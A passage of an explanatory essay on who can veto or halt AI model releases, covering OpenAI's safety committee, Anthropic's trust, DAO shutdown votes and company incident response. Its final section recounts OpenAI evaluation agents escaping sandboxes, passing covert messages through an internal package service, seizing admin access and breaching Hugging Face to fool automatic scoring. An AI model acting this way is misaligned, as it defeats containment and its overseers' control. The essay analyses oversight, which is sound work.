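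Microsoft then offered jobs to Altman and to any staff who wanted to follow. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. One of them was Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who had voted for the dismissal as a director. Many employees expected to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and the dismissal put that deal at risk. Within five days the two sides had agreed on Altman's return, and three of the four directors who had voted for the dismissal were leaving the board.

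OpenAI's board never lost its legal power. It could have refused to give way, but then most of the staff might have gone to Microsoft, which already had a licence to OpenAI's technology, and the nonprofit would have controlled very little.

Two of the departing directors, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, blamed financial pressure, writing in *The Economist* in May 2024 that self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives". Toner also said that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, and that Altman had given it inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. If so, the board failed the access requirement long before anyone threatened to resign.

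OpenAI's new board gave a different account of Altman's dismissal after hiring the law firm WilmerHale to review it. The board published a summary of the review in March 2024 that attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust. According to the summary, the old board had acted within its discretion, but Altman's conduct had not required his removal, and concerns about product safety or the pace of development had not driven the decision. OpenAI did not publish the full review.

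On either account, the directors can also be criticized for giving the staff almost no reasons and having no successor whom the staff would follow. Even employees who weren't thinking about their shares might have sided with a popular chief executive against a board that would not explain itself. The share sale must have mattered to some of them, but the letter alone can't show how many.

The advocacy group Public Citizen took the first view much further in its *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings*, telling the attorneys general of California and Delaware that OpenAI had clearly been functioning as a for-profit at least since that November. This seems too strong a reading of those five days, since the old directors got something in return for leaving. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, came back without their board seats, and Altman accepted the review. But Altman was back on the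 board by March.

Vetoing a single release requires much less of a company than dismissing its leader. The staff keep working under the same chief executive while Heron's release is delayed.

### What OpenAI promised two attorneys general

In May 2024, OpenAI created a Safety and Security Committee led by four directors, including its chief executive, Sam Altman (OpenAI, 2024). A committee is badly placed to restrain a chief executive who sits on it. Altman left the committee that September, and Zico Kolter, a machine-learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair.

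Its present powers come largely from OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025. *What OpenAI told California's Attorney General*, a commentary on a company letter, reports that OpenAI conceded that nonprofit oversight had deterred investors. OpenAI's first plan would have removed the nonprofit from oversight of the business, but the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in those states, pressed for a different arrangement. A charity, the OpenAI Foundation, now controls a for-profit company, OpenAI Group, and owned about a quarter of its stock at the restructuring.

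The company is a public benefit corporation, a business whose directors must consider society as well as shareholders. Ebrahim (2026) notes that the board of such a corporation decides for itself how to weigh those interests. But on safety and security matters, the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) allows the company's directors to consider only the mission, not the stockholders' financial interests. The mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. Delaware secured the same commitment, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

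The committee belongs to the Foundation, and the company had to grant it a contractual "effective approval right" over safety and security actions. The committee can halt a release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The chair cannot be a director of the company but can attend all of its board meetings and must receive whatever its directors regularly receive. If the two organisations can't agree on what staff and resources the Foundation reasonably needs, the Foundation's board decides.

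On paper, this is close to the authority that the *Columbia* investigators wanted, and it goes beyond the board's power of reversal in OpenAI's 2025 framework. If the committee holds an approval right, Heron's release must wait for the committee's approval. But OpenAI has not published the contract, so outsiders can't tell whether a release can go ahead if the committee does nothing.

The best evidence that the committee uses its power is Kolter's May 2026 testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI. Kolter said that the committee had formally requested a delay twice, that it had delayed other models by asking for more data before its final review, and that nobody had pushed back. His mention of a final review suggests that the committee examines models before their release. OpenAI has not said when or why these delays happened.

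### How independent the committee is

In September 2026, Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of the restructuring, checked OpenAI against twenty commitments in the agreements. It rated five as met and eight as presumably met, and called OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" on three: the duty to consider only the mission, the resources owed to the Foundation, and the requirement that a majority of the company's directors be independent.

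On the first point, the coalition relies mainly on the breach of Hugging Face. OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to a test on 27 June and advised that stopping it "was not required". On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server, and three days later OpenAI resumed its cyber tests. The coalition doubts that people thinking only of the mission would have carried on. This is a weak inference, because engineers can misjudge a danger without thinking of profit, and the mission-only rule binds directors, not engineers. The coalition has a stronger point when it asks whether anyone told the committee about the earlier escapes. OpenAI has said the committee is overseeing the investigation, which doesn't answer the question.

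Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the Foundation employs anyone to help it oversee the company. The committee's members are part-time directors. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization". A part-time committee with no staff of its own can ask good questions, but it will have trouble finding out what the company has left out of the answers.

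Altman is the only manager on the company's board, so OpenAI can say that most of its directors are independent. But by the coalition's count, six of the Foundation's ten directors at the time, including Altman, had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. Taylor runs Sierra, which builds chatbots on OpenAI's models, and Adam D'Angelo runs Quora, a major customer. *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026) reports that the company added the heads of Nubank and BNY in July as it considered a stock market listing. Both banks are also customers. Under the memorandum, the company's board decides whether a director's outside interests are a problem.

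The coalition also complained that OpenAI had not yet appointed a second director who would serve only on the Foundation's board, which the agreements required within a year. OpenAI met this requirement on 9 September 2026, seven weeks before the deadline, by appointing Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center and once led alignment research at OpenAI. The OpenAI Foundation announced that he would join its board and the safety committee but would be only a non-voting observer on the company's board.

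*OpenAI Report Card*, a critics' assessment published a year after the restructuring, calls this the bare minimum because nine of the Foundation's eleven directors still sit on both boards. The count is right, though a seven-week margin is hardly "last minute". Christiano also does not sound like a captive director. In a statement quoted in Ammon News' *OpenAI adds a prominent AI doomer to its board of directors* (2026), Christiano wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of catastrophic loss of control to an acceptable level.

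The overlap matters less for safety decisions than for removing directors. When making safety decisions, directors of either organisation are legally required to serve only the mission. But a nonprofit has no shareholders and its board chooses its own members, so the nine directors who also govern the company could vote out the two who don't. OpenAI must notify the California Attorney General before it materially changes the committee's authority, but the memorandum has no similar rule for changing the committee's members.

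Someone also has to decide what counts as a safety matter. Suppose Altman wants to launch a new model a week before a rival releases one. The directors may consider profit only if the launch date is a business question rather than a safety question. OpenAI has not published how it distinguishes between them.

The mission is also open to wide interpretation. Gioino (2026) reports that OpenAI removed all safety language from its mission statement when it restructured. Delaware still described the mission as including safe development, but a director who believes AI will soon cure diseases could sincerely argue that a fast release serves humanity best.

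The OpenAI Foundation, the charity that is supposed to restrain the company, is also one of the biggest winners if the company succeeds. It had $167 billion by December 2026, mostly in OpenAI stock, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). A delay that took 1% off OpenAI's value would cost the Foundation well over a billion dollars on paper. The Foundation would also receive extra shares if the stock rose at least tenfold within fifteen years, a term that Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) criticised as a reward for speed. The conflict is milder than if the directors owned shares themselves, because they wouldn't pocket this money, but a director who wants to fund medical research will still notice the conflict.

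### Anthropic's trust and the founders' share

Anthropic relies on a body that chooses directors. When the company applied to list its shares in October 2026, it set out five classes of stock.

| Class | Who holds it | What it can vote on |
|---|---|---|
| A | The public, as well as the founders | General matters, with at most 49.9% of the vote |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters |
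| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | General matters, with 50.1% of the vote |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | The election and removal of a majority of the board |

The single founders' share elects the directors whom the Trust doesn't. According to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026), the share lapses once the holding company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. If a majority of the founders can't agree on how to vote the share, its votes are split in the same proportions as the public shareholders' votes. A serious quarrel among the founders would therefore let public shareholders make these decisions.

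The Trust does well on the first two requirements. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes arrangements meant to insulate the trustees from any financial interest in the company. Four of the five seats were filled in October: Neil Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. The founders, by contrast, each own about 240 million ordinary shares, though each has pledged to give away 80% of their equity.

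Anthropic's directors have a weaker legal duty than OpenAI's. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct materially affects, and its public purpose of developing AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. A director elected by the Trust may therefore weigh lost revenue when deciding whether to hold back a model. OpenAI's directors may not do so once they accept that they are deciding a safety matter.

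The bigger difference is that OpenAI's committee can halt a release and Anthropic's trustees cannot, though under Anthropic's 2025 policy the trustees heard about release decisions before those took effect. Suppose they learn on a Monday that Anthropic will release a model on Friday, and they think it is dangerous. They can try to persuade the directors they elected. If that fails, they can replace those directors with people who will order the chief executive to stop, or who will dismiss the chief executive, but this would be hard to do by Friday.

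Trustees who replaced half the board to stop a popular product would be doing something similar to what OpenAI's old board tried in 2023. They could expect resignations and furious investors, and would have to be willing to persist despite both. A narrower power, such as a right to delay any release by thirty days, would be much easier to use.

The Trust's power over the board can influence a release even if the Trust never removes a director. Directors who owe their seats to the trustees will probably listen to them, and a chief executive who answers to such a board has a reason to avoid a confrontation. Nobody outside Anthropic can see how much this happens.

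People have disputed for years how secure the Trust is against the company's owners. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), written by the Trust's designers for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, described a plan for the Trust to elect one of five directors at first and eventually three. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that a supermajority of stockholders could amend the Trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a later reading of the company's charter, concluded that Anthropic could not disempower the Trust as long as the Trust's special stock existed, which it said "seems crazy".

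Both readings predate the listing. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that under the new terms the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust, and that the Trust will run Anthropic only once enough founders have left. If that is right, the trustees' power depends on at least one of those groups staying on their side. Employees may well side with the trustees in a real emergency, since many joined Anthropic because of its stance on safety, but they also own stock, which may give them a financial reason not to.

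Mowshowitz adds that the Trust looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety. The trustees fit this description. They are eminent and have experience in security, public policy and science, but at least three have other jobs, and none is known mainly for work on AI. OpenAI's committee has Kolter and Christiano, who could read a technical safety report and see what was missing. Anthropic could narrow the gap by giving the trustees specialist staff whom management can't dismiss.

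### What a listing changes

Public shareholders have little voting power over Anthropic. The company warned them in the filing that they generally "will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter" put to stockholders. An activist fund can't buy a majority of the votes and demand faster releases, as it might at an ordinary company. The founders can also give away nearly all their shares and keep their voting power, so if they honour their pledges, the people in control will have less money at stake.

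Microsoft and OpenAI's employees had no vote in November 2023, but they still prevailed over the board. A stock market listing gives staff a daily price for their shares and an easy way to sell them, and investors can drive the share price down within minutes if a company shelves a model. Mowshowitz interprets the filing to mean that Anthropic's core plan is to have AI build better AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails. Trustees who wanted to slow that work would be opposing the plan that investors had just paid for.

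If OpenAI lists its shares, its public shareholders may get a little more direct power. Not For Private Gain explains that only the Foundation can appoint the company's directors, but a two-thirds vote of the company's shareholders can also remove up to one-third of the board in any twelve months. If the Foundation votes a 26% stake against a removal, the other shareholders need about 90% of their own votes (66.7 out of 74). They need 86% if the stake is 22.3%, which is the coalition's calculation if OpenAI's March 2026 fundraising consisted entirely of new shares, and 78% if it is 15%. Selling new shares to the public would lower the Foundation's percentage further.

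Investors could not remove members of the safety committee, who sit on the OpenAI Foundation's board. They could remove sympathetic directors from the company, though the Foundation could then appoint replacements. The coalition wants OpenAI to confirm that the committee's contractual rights and the Foundation's power to choose directors will remain in place after a stock market listing. The California Attorney General must get at least 21 days' notice before the Foundation agrees to a reduction in its control.

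### To whom the holders answer

Every protection against pressure also makes a bad decision harder to correct. Nobody outside the OpenAI Foundation elects its directors. If a handful of people misread a test and keep a safe model off the market for a year, customers who needed it cannot appeal. In the earlier example of three reviewers, the single veto blocked 27% of safe models, and some of those might have helped find new medicines or protect hospitals from hackers. The phrase "benefits all of humanity" doesn't constrain directors much either, since a clever one could use it to defend almost any decision.

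This objection is weaker against a narrow power. A committee that can only hold back a release can't launch a dangerous product or sell the company, and its mistakes usually cause delay. Delay can be expensive, but the company can make its case again the next month with better evidence. Control of a board majority affects everything a company does, so Anthropic's Trust owes the public a better answer to the objection than OpenAI's committee does.

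People with a veto can also be protected from those who profit and still answer to others. Judges and central bankers have secure terms but must publish their reasons. OpenAI's agreements give the supervising role to the two attorneys general, who are elected. Members of a Foundation committee must be available to meet California's office twice a year and senior company executives every quarter, and a court in San Francisco can settle disputes. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, California is already investigating the Hugging Face breach.

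Elected officials face other pressures, however. The California memorandum opens with OpenAI's jobs and its billion-dollar contribution to the state's economy, and its first commitment is to keep the company's headquarters in California. An attorney general who wants OpenAI to stay may hesitate to act against it.

*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* quotes the Trust's designers as saying that its original terms allowed the company and groups of long-standing stockholders to enforce the trust agreement. This is odd because they are among the people the trustees are supposed to be independent of. They may be good at spotting trustees who neglect their work, but they are less likely to complain about trustees who approve too much.

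A public record would expose lazy or arbitrary vetoes as well as timid approvals. NASA's "no-go" votes and the reasons for them became public within days. The public learned of the two formal delays at OpenAI because of a lawsuit. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) at least closes with a commentary from the Trust. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to disclose in its first annual mission report when and how the committee has used its powers. OpenAI has announced rules for the outside assessors it brought in this November, covering conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and publication. It has not disclosed the details of its conflict policy for directors, who have far more power over a release.

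If a listed company publishes its committee's decisions, members may be slower to refuse a release when they know that a refusal will knock billions off the company's market value the next morning. The company could reduce that pressure by publishing the committee's reasons a few months later, although securities law may force it to announce a major delay sooner. It could also publish approvals given despite a written objection, so that approval also carries some reputational risk.

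## When token holders control an AI project

Anthropic's public shareholders have no vote on whether the company releases a model, but investors in a token-governed project could have one. Such a project is usually called a decentralised autonomous organisation, or DAO. It keeps its rules in smart contracts, which are programs stored on a blockchain (a record that many independent computers maintain together). Token holders vote on changes to the project, usually with one vote per token, and anyone can normally buy more tokens on an exchange. *Slaying the Dragon* (Balietti, Saggese and colleagues, 2025) lists concentrated holdings and low participation among the main problems of DAOs, and both matter a great deal for a shutdown vote.

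Most DAOs manage money, so nearly all the evidence on how their controls work comes from finance.

### From proposal to execution

Suppose the project that owns Heron had copied the unusually detailed rules of Arbitrum, a network that processes transactions for the Ethereum blockchain. *The Amended Constitution of the ArbitrumDAO* recommends a week of discussion and then a week-long informal poll before any formal proposal. To force a formal vote, a proposer needs the backing of at least a million tokens. Three days later the contracts record how many votes each holder has, and voting runs for 14 to 16 days.

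A proposal passes if it gets more yes votes than no votes and reaches a quorum. For changes to the software or the constitution, yes votes and abstentions must add up to half of all delegated tokens, meaning tokens that someone is registered to vote with. This quorum can't fall below 150 million tokens or rise above 450 million. For spending decisions, the quorum is 40% of delegated tokens, with a minimum of 100 million and a maximum of 300 million.

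The contracts then wait eight days, send a message to Ethereum, wait another three days and carry out the change automatically. Counting from the informal poll, the process takes at least 42 days for a software or constitutional change and 27 days for most other decisions. The waiting periods give users who object time to withdraw their money. That protection would do little against a dangerous model, because most of the people the model could hurt would not be users with money to withdraw.

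This process is slow but sound as a release gate, since Heron stays unreleased until enough holders approve. It is far too slow to work as an off-switch, because Heron would run for another 35 days even if the proposer skipped the poll.

Automatic execution also affects only what the contracts control. The contracts can move money or replace software on the blockchain, but if Heron runs on an ordinary server, someone has to turn that server off unless it was built to respond to the contracts.

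### Emergency routes

Arbitrum gives its emergency powers to a Security Council of twelve elected members. If nine sign, they can change the software immediately, but only in a true security emergency, and they must later publish a report justifying the change. Nine members can also approve routine upgrades, which then go through waiting periods. The constitution recommends that no more than three members come from one organisation, because four could block any action by refusing to sign.

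A high threshold makes a power hard to abuse but also hard to use. If each of the twelve members independently has an 80% chance of being reachable within the hour, at least nine will be reachable about 79% of the time, and nine must still agree.

The council can also install new software, which is far more power than anyone needs to switch off a model. A pause guardian has less power, since it can halt a system but can't restart it. The council at ENS, a service that gives readable names to blockchain addresses, is similar to a pause guardian. Four of its eight members can cancel a malicious proposal before it takes effect, but the council can't propose or change anything. According to ENS DAO, token holders created the council because few of them voted while the treasury was large. With the same 80% availability, at least four of the eight members would be reachable 99% of the time. A low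 threshold is reasonable here because the worst the members can do is block something useful.

Four guardians could order a pause of Heron within minutes, and a restart would need an ordinary vote of the token holders. If the holders failed to reach a quorum, Heron would stay off. A mistaken pause would last for weeks, though, so the guardians would need to be fairly sure a pause was needed before ordering one.

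MakerDAO, which issues the dollar-linked token Dai, let a minority of holders of its governance token, MKR, shut the system down by depositing enough MKR in its Emergency Shutdown Module, as described in *Setting the Emergency Shutdown Module (ESM) Threshold*. The module destroyed the deposits at once. According to MakerDAO's *The Emergency Shutdown Process for Multi-Collateral Dai (MCD)*, a shutdown would stop the protocol and let users claim the assets they were owed. The module was meant partly for cases where a malicious majority had taken over the voting.

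But the majority would see the deposits and could disable the module before the total reached the threshold, and the depositors would have lost their tokens for nothing. Sky's *Emergency Shutdown*, the documentation under the project's new name, therefore warns holders who can't reach the threshold alone against depositing tokens and hoping others join. It advises them to organise first, preferably in secret. Delegates couldn't help much, since they could not deposit tokens entrusted to them by others.

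The threshold also kept rising. MakerDAO's *Raise the ESM Minimum Threshold, MKR Vesting* (2022) raised it from 100,000 to 150,000 MKR, and Sky's *Aave Lido Market USDS DDM Parameters Adjustments* (2024) raised it from 300,000 to 500,000. Fewer than a million MKR existed, so a tool meant for a minority of holders now required more than half of all tokens. Holders had committed 0.001306 MKR by March 2025, according to the counter on MakerDAO's *Emergency Shutdown Module*. That May, Sky (2025) proposed disabling the module by setting the threshold to infinity, as part of a move to a new token. The module is now out of use.

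Sky was adding narrower emergency tools over the same period. The 2024 proposal that raised the threshold to 500,000 also introduced ready-made measures that skip the usual delay, and the 2025 proposal that disabled the module introduced a way to cancel pending changes. These tools are probably more practical than shutting down everything, but they help the majority act faster. A minority that believes the majority is the danger can no longer trigger a shutdown on its own.

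### Borrowed votes at Beanstalk

Beanstalk, another issuer of a dollar-linked token, lost its treasury through its emergency voting procedure. The rules allowed a two-thirds majority to carry out a proposal after 24 hours, and newly acquired tokens counted immediately. On 17 April 2022 an attacker borrowed about $1 billion through a flash loan, which is taken out and repaid within a single transaction, and used it to buy enough votes to pass a proposal that sent the project's funds to the attacker. *Balancing Security and Liquidity* (2025) puts the attacker's share of the vote at 80% and the amount transferred at $182 million. Beanstalk Farms' *Beanstalk Governance Exploit* (2022), the development team's own statement, puts the loss at about $77 million of users' assets, apparently excluding Beanstalk's own tokens.

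Voting weight is supposed to ensure that the people who decide have something at stake. This attacker had almost nothing at stake because they repaid the loan moments after the vote. Nobody used the 24-hour wait to stop the proposal. After the money was gone, the developers shut off governance and paused the system.

Arbitrum's rules would prevent this particular attack, because the contracts count votes on a fixed date and wait before acting. They would not stop someone who bought the tokens and kept them for a few weeks. *SoK* (2024), a survey of attacks on DAOs, found that many of these organisations have individual holders with enough tokens to take control. If the organisation owned Heron, a buyer could acquire a majority, vote to publish the weights and then sell the tokens. Relaunching the project, as Beanstalk's developers could after a theft, would not undo the publication.

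### What a shutdown vote costs the voters

Even in an honest vote, token holders have a financial reason to reject a shutdown. Suppose Heron's tokens are worth $2 billion in total and a shutdown would cut their price by 60%. Someone who owns 1% has $20 million in tokens and would lose $12 million if the vote passed. All the holders together would lose $1.2 billion.

Now suppose that leaving Heron on carries a 10% chance of a disaster that would do $50 billion of damage and make the tokens worthless. The expected damage is $5 billion, over four times what the holders would lose from a shutdown. But spread evenly across the world's eight billion people, it comes to about 60 cents each, so the holder's share of the benefit from avoiding it is trivial.

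The holder has some selfish reason to worry, because the disaster would wipe out the tokens. If Heron keeps running, they are worth $18 million on average (a 90% chance of $20 million). After a shutdown they are worth $8 million. A purely selfish holder would therefore vote for shutdown only if the chance of disaster, *p*, were above 60%, where 20 × (1 − *p*) falls below 8. If everyone's losses counted, shutdown would be worthwhile once *p* exceeded about 2.3%, where 52 × *p* exceeds 1.2 (in billions of dollars). Counting Heron's value to its customers would raise that second threshold somewhat, but selfish holders would still keep the model running at many levels of risk that justify a shutdown.

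The 60% threshold is the same for holdings of any size, since every holder loses the same fraction, but size does affect behaviour. Someone with $500 in tokens would lose only $300 and might gladly accept that to prevent a disaster. Yet a single small vote almost never decides the outcome, so most small holders won't spend an evening reading a safety report, and many won't vote.

Large holders then decide. Suppose one fund owns 20% of Heron's tokens and opposes a shutdown, while 70% of the other votes cast support it. The result depends on how many of the others turn up:

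| Turnout among the other holders | For shutdown (share of all tokens) | Against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 56% | 44% | Passes |
| 50% | 28% | 32% | Fails |
| 10% | 5.6% | 22.4% | Fails |

Shutdown passes only if more than 62.5% of the other tokens vote. Real turnout can be far lower. Arbitrum DAO's *Constitutional AIP* (2024), a proposal on the Security Council's own rules, drew 188.69 million votes from 4,172 addresses, or about 5.4% of the tokens that could vote. The quorum was then 5%, or 175.92 million. Hardly anyone opposed the proposal, but it would have failed if the holders of 13 million of those tokens had stayed away. Arbitrum DAO later considered lowering the quorum to 4.5%, then switched to counting only delegated tokens.

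Concentrated token ownership can also help. A conscientious founder with 20% of the tokens could carry a shutdown vote when few others voted, and a large holder can afford to hire experts. But safety then depends on the character of one rich person, which voting was supposed to avoid.

A module like MakerDAO's would make the incentive worse. A holder with 1% who commits all their tokens loses the full $20 million, while one who lets others trigger the shutdown keeps $8 million. So even if every holder wants Heron shut down, each has a reason to wait for someone else to do it.

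Token holders do sometimes vote to close a project. The survey of attacks describes how DigixDAO's token holders voted to dissolve it and take back its treasury, which was worth more than all of the tokens, so the shutdown paid them. A project could try to copy this by promising to compensate its holders, but Heron would have to keep $1.2 billion in reserve to compensate them in full.

### What token-governed AI projects have written down

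Bittensor is a network whose participants earn a token called TAO by supplying AI services and computing power. Its token holders don't currently control it. Bittensor's *Governance* states that there is no on-chain voting and that three Opentensor Foundation keys, known as the Triumvirate, control privileged operations such as software upgrades.

Bittensor's *Governance Plan* (2026) describes a planned replacement for this system. Two of the three Triumvirate members would have to approve a proposal within seven days, or it would fail. An approved proposal would then go to up to 32 reviewers, drawn from the largest stakeholders and the owners of the most valuable subnets (the network's separate markets for particular services), who would have between 24 hours and two days to object. If 51% of them objected, the proposal would be cancelled; otherwise it would take effect automatically. As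 of August 2026 the new system was not in use, and Bittensor's *Releases* does not list it among the upgrades made or announced since.

None of these documents covers releasing or shutting down an AI model. The release notes mention switches that can freeze one kind of activity, but these switches apply to trading baskets of tokens.

A dispute in April 2026 shows how unclear it is who controls Bittensor. Unchained's *Covenant AI Calls Bittensor Decentralization Theatre, Exits Network as TAO Falls 15%* reports that Covenant AI, which had built the network's best-known model, quit and accused Bittensor's co-founder, Jacob Steeves, of controlling the Triumvirate and cutting off Covenant's income. Steeves replied that he could not suspend those payments, according to The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026). If Covenant was right, one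 person could cut off a project's income without any published procedure. Steeves's account implies that he lacked even this crude means of shutting a project down. TAO lost more than 15% of its value because one developer left, so a 60% fall after the shutdown of a project's main model seems plausible.

The Artificial Superintelligence Alliance is a partnership of AI and blockchain projects that share a token, FET. ASI Alliance's *Governance* describes token votes on network upgrades, funding and operating parameters, with each member project keeping its own procedures. ASI Alliance's *Leadership and Governance* adds a governing council that oversees the merged token network. Neither specifies who may approve a model's release or order its shutdown. A member company could presumably still switch off a model on its own servers, but token holders have no stated right to make it do so. The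 Alliance also cannot count on keeping its members. The Block's *Ocean Protocol withdraws from AI token alliance with Fetch.ai and SingularityNET* reports that Ocean Protocol, one of the three founders, withdrew its directors and resigned with immediate effect in October 2025.

The silence may be partly deliberate. In *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 1*, the Alliance's chief executive, Ben Goertzel, describes infrastructure for running AI on machines around the world "with no central owner or controller". Goertzel argues that if advanced AI doesn't need giant data centres, there would be no obvious chokepoint for enforcing a pause. Goertzel claims that decentralisation rules out some dangers and, with the right design, gives better odds than a corporate or military monopoly, but not that it is automatically safe. Leaving out a central off switch means nobody can seize it or use it in an emergency,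 and Goertzel's case depends on the AI being safe enough not to need one.

### Keeping the token price out of the decision

The most direct remedy is to take safety decisions away from token votes and give them to a council. Members wouldn't have to weigh $12 million against 60 cents, and they could act in hours. But token holders usually keep the power to change the rules. Arbitrum's token holders can strip its council of emergency powers, or abolish it, through an ordinary constitutional proposal. That would take at least 35 days, so the council could act first, but the holders might abolish it afterward. A stronger rule would require a larger majority to weaken the council than to create it.

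Fixed terms protect individual members. Arbitrum's council members serve for two years, and holders can remove one early only if at least 10% of votable tokens take part (counting votes for removal and abstentions) and five-sixths of the votes favour removal. A member can therefore survive with slightly more than one supporting vote for every five against. Nine council members can also remove a colleague, which weakens the protection if most of them own tokens. A member who wants another term still has to please the holders, so a single long term would be safer than a renewable short one.

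Banning council members from holding tokens would remove the most obvious conflict of interest. Arbitrum has a general rule against conflicts, but its examples, ties to competitors and a history of exploiting projects, don't include owning the token. Any ban should also cover bets that the price will fall. A council member who had bet $1 million against Heron's token would gain about $600,000 by shutting the model down. A ban would be hard to enforce when people can trade under pseudonyms, and it would exclude some of the people who know the system best. Paying members well in ordinary money would help recruit them, but it wouldn't make the ban easier to enforce.

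Automatic expiry guards against a council that holds on to its powers or abuses them. After two years, anyone can end the ENS council's power to cancel proposals unless token holders have renewed it. In 2026, ENS DAO proposed allowing renewal by a single vote. The worry behind expiry dates is reasonable. When Sky held an emergency vote in February 2025 on looser borrowing terms, Blockworks' *Emergency Sky proposal sparks governance debate* asked whether the vote had protected the project or consolidated control, since the terms could help the founder, who had borrowed heavily against the token. But with a turnout of 5%, a useful safety power could also lapse because too few people voted to renew it.

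A pause the council has ordered should remain in force even if the council's powers expire. If the project let Heron restart after thirty days unless someone acted, restart approval would become a formality.

Moving the decision out of the token vote would help the most of these remedies, because the other three only matter once someone other than the holders can stop Heron. A small council would avoid most of the failures above if its only power were to pause Heron and its members had no financial interest in the token and served a single long term. But the holders would have to consent to the council before they knew what they would lose by it.

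Token holders cannot recall a model once its weights have spread. Smart contracts can stop payments or withdraw a licence to use the network, but they can't delete copies from other people's computers. Covenant's 72-billion-parameter model, trained on Bittensor, has openly licensed weights, according to Particle.news' *Covenant AI Quits Bittensor Over Centralization Claims as TAO Falls*, so even a unanimous vote of TAO holders could not withdraw it. Developers trained that model across more than seventy separate nodes. If independent operators keep copies of a model while they train it, the project loses control of the weights before anyone votes on a release, and the last vote that can prevent their spread is the one on whether to start training.

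## How a company halts a running system

A company that runs its model on its own machines can stop every copy it is running without holding a vote, which a project's token holders can't do. Carrying out the order can take less than a minute. Most of the delay comes earlier, while people fail to notice a problem or can't decide what to do about it. In 2026, OpenAI halted the tests behind its worst incident almost eight weeks after the first sighting of forbidden behaviour by its agents.

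### Six steps

Suppose a few thousand copies of Heron are working as agents inside the company, and one of them does something alarming.

| Step | Who acts | What they need authority to do |
|---|---|---|
| A warning appears | A monitor, or an employee who sees something odd | Look into any run, including other teams' runs |
| The warning reaches someone | The engineer on call | Wake senior people at night |
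| Someone judges it | A responder who understands AI agents | Treat an unexplained warning as real |
| Activity stops | Whoever operates the machines | End another team's work without that team's consent |
| Investigators find the cause | People who did not run the system | Keep Heron off and read everything it did |
| Someone approves a restart | A person with no deadline to meet | Refuse |

Heron is still running during the first four steps, so each hour of delay gives it another hour to do damage. Delay after the fourth step mostly costs money.

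### What OpenAI's staff knew, and when

The agents that broke into Hugging Face were working in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that were supposed to keep them off the internet and apart from one another. They got out through an internal service that supplied software packages, and also used it to leave each other messages. In August, OpenAI published a technical report with a timeline showing what its staff knew at each point when they might have stopped the runs.

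By 26 May, agents in training had reached the internet. Around the same time, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and several cases of forbidden internet access. OpenAI hasn't said whether that team could stop the runs or whom it told. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, writes accurately that OpenAI saw models escaping and let the evaluation run, but this sounds like a single decision by people who had all the information. The people who later led the response did not have it.

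On 27 June, a security tool flagged suspicious scanning of the internal network. Responders traced it to ExploitGym, a test in which agents try to break into practice software. They also found that the agents were using the package service as a message board and a route into the network. The on-call staff then advised that stopping the run was not required.

These responders had the best chance of anyone involved to prevent the breach, because they had found the right explanation two weeks before it happened. It's unclear whether they could have ordered a stop themselves, since "advised" suggests that someone else made the decision. Their advice is easier to understand because ExploitGym tells agents to attack things, so an attack during the test may have looked like normal test behavior. They also seem to have missed that the agents had gained administrator access to the package service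 the day before. Rosenbacke and colleagues write that engineers did not understand what the traffic meant until July, which fits the team in May much better than the responders in June.

The agents' activity crashed the package service late on 4 July. While restoring it the next day, responders found the unauthorised administrator accounts and opened a security incident. They took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials, rebuilt the service and blocked the routes they knew about. The intrusion came from OpenAI's own test, but they responded as they should have to an outside attack. The leaders in charge did not know about the message board that on-call staff had identified eight days earlier.

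OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July. Its report doesn't name who approved the restart. Whoever approved it could have known that engineers had closed the holes, but probably couldn't have known why the agents kept looking for new ones. Within about a day, agents were back on the internet and had built another message board.

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the restart, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with a researcher from the safety organisation Redwood Research. Roughly 1,200 of them found the new board, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, which was aimed at finding a way to fool the test's automatic scoring.

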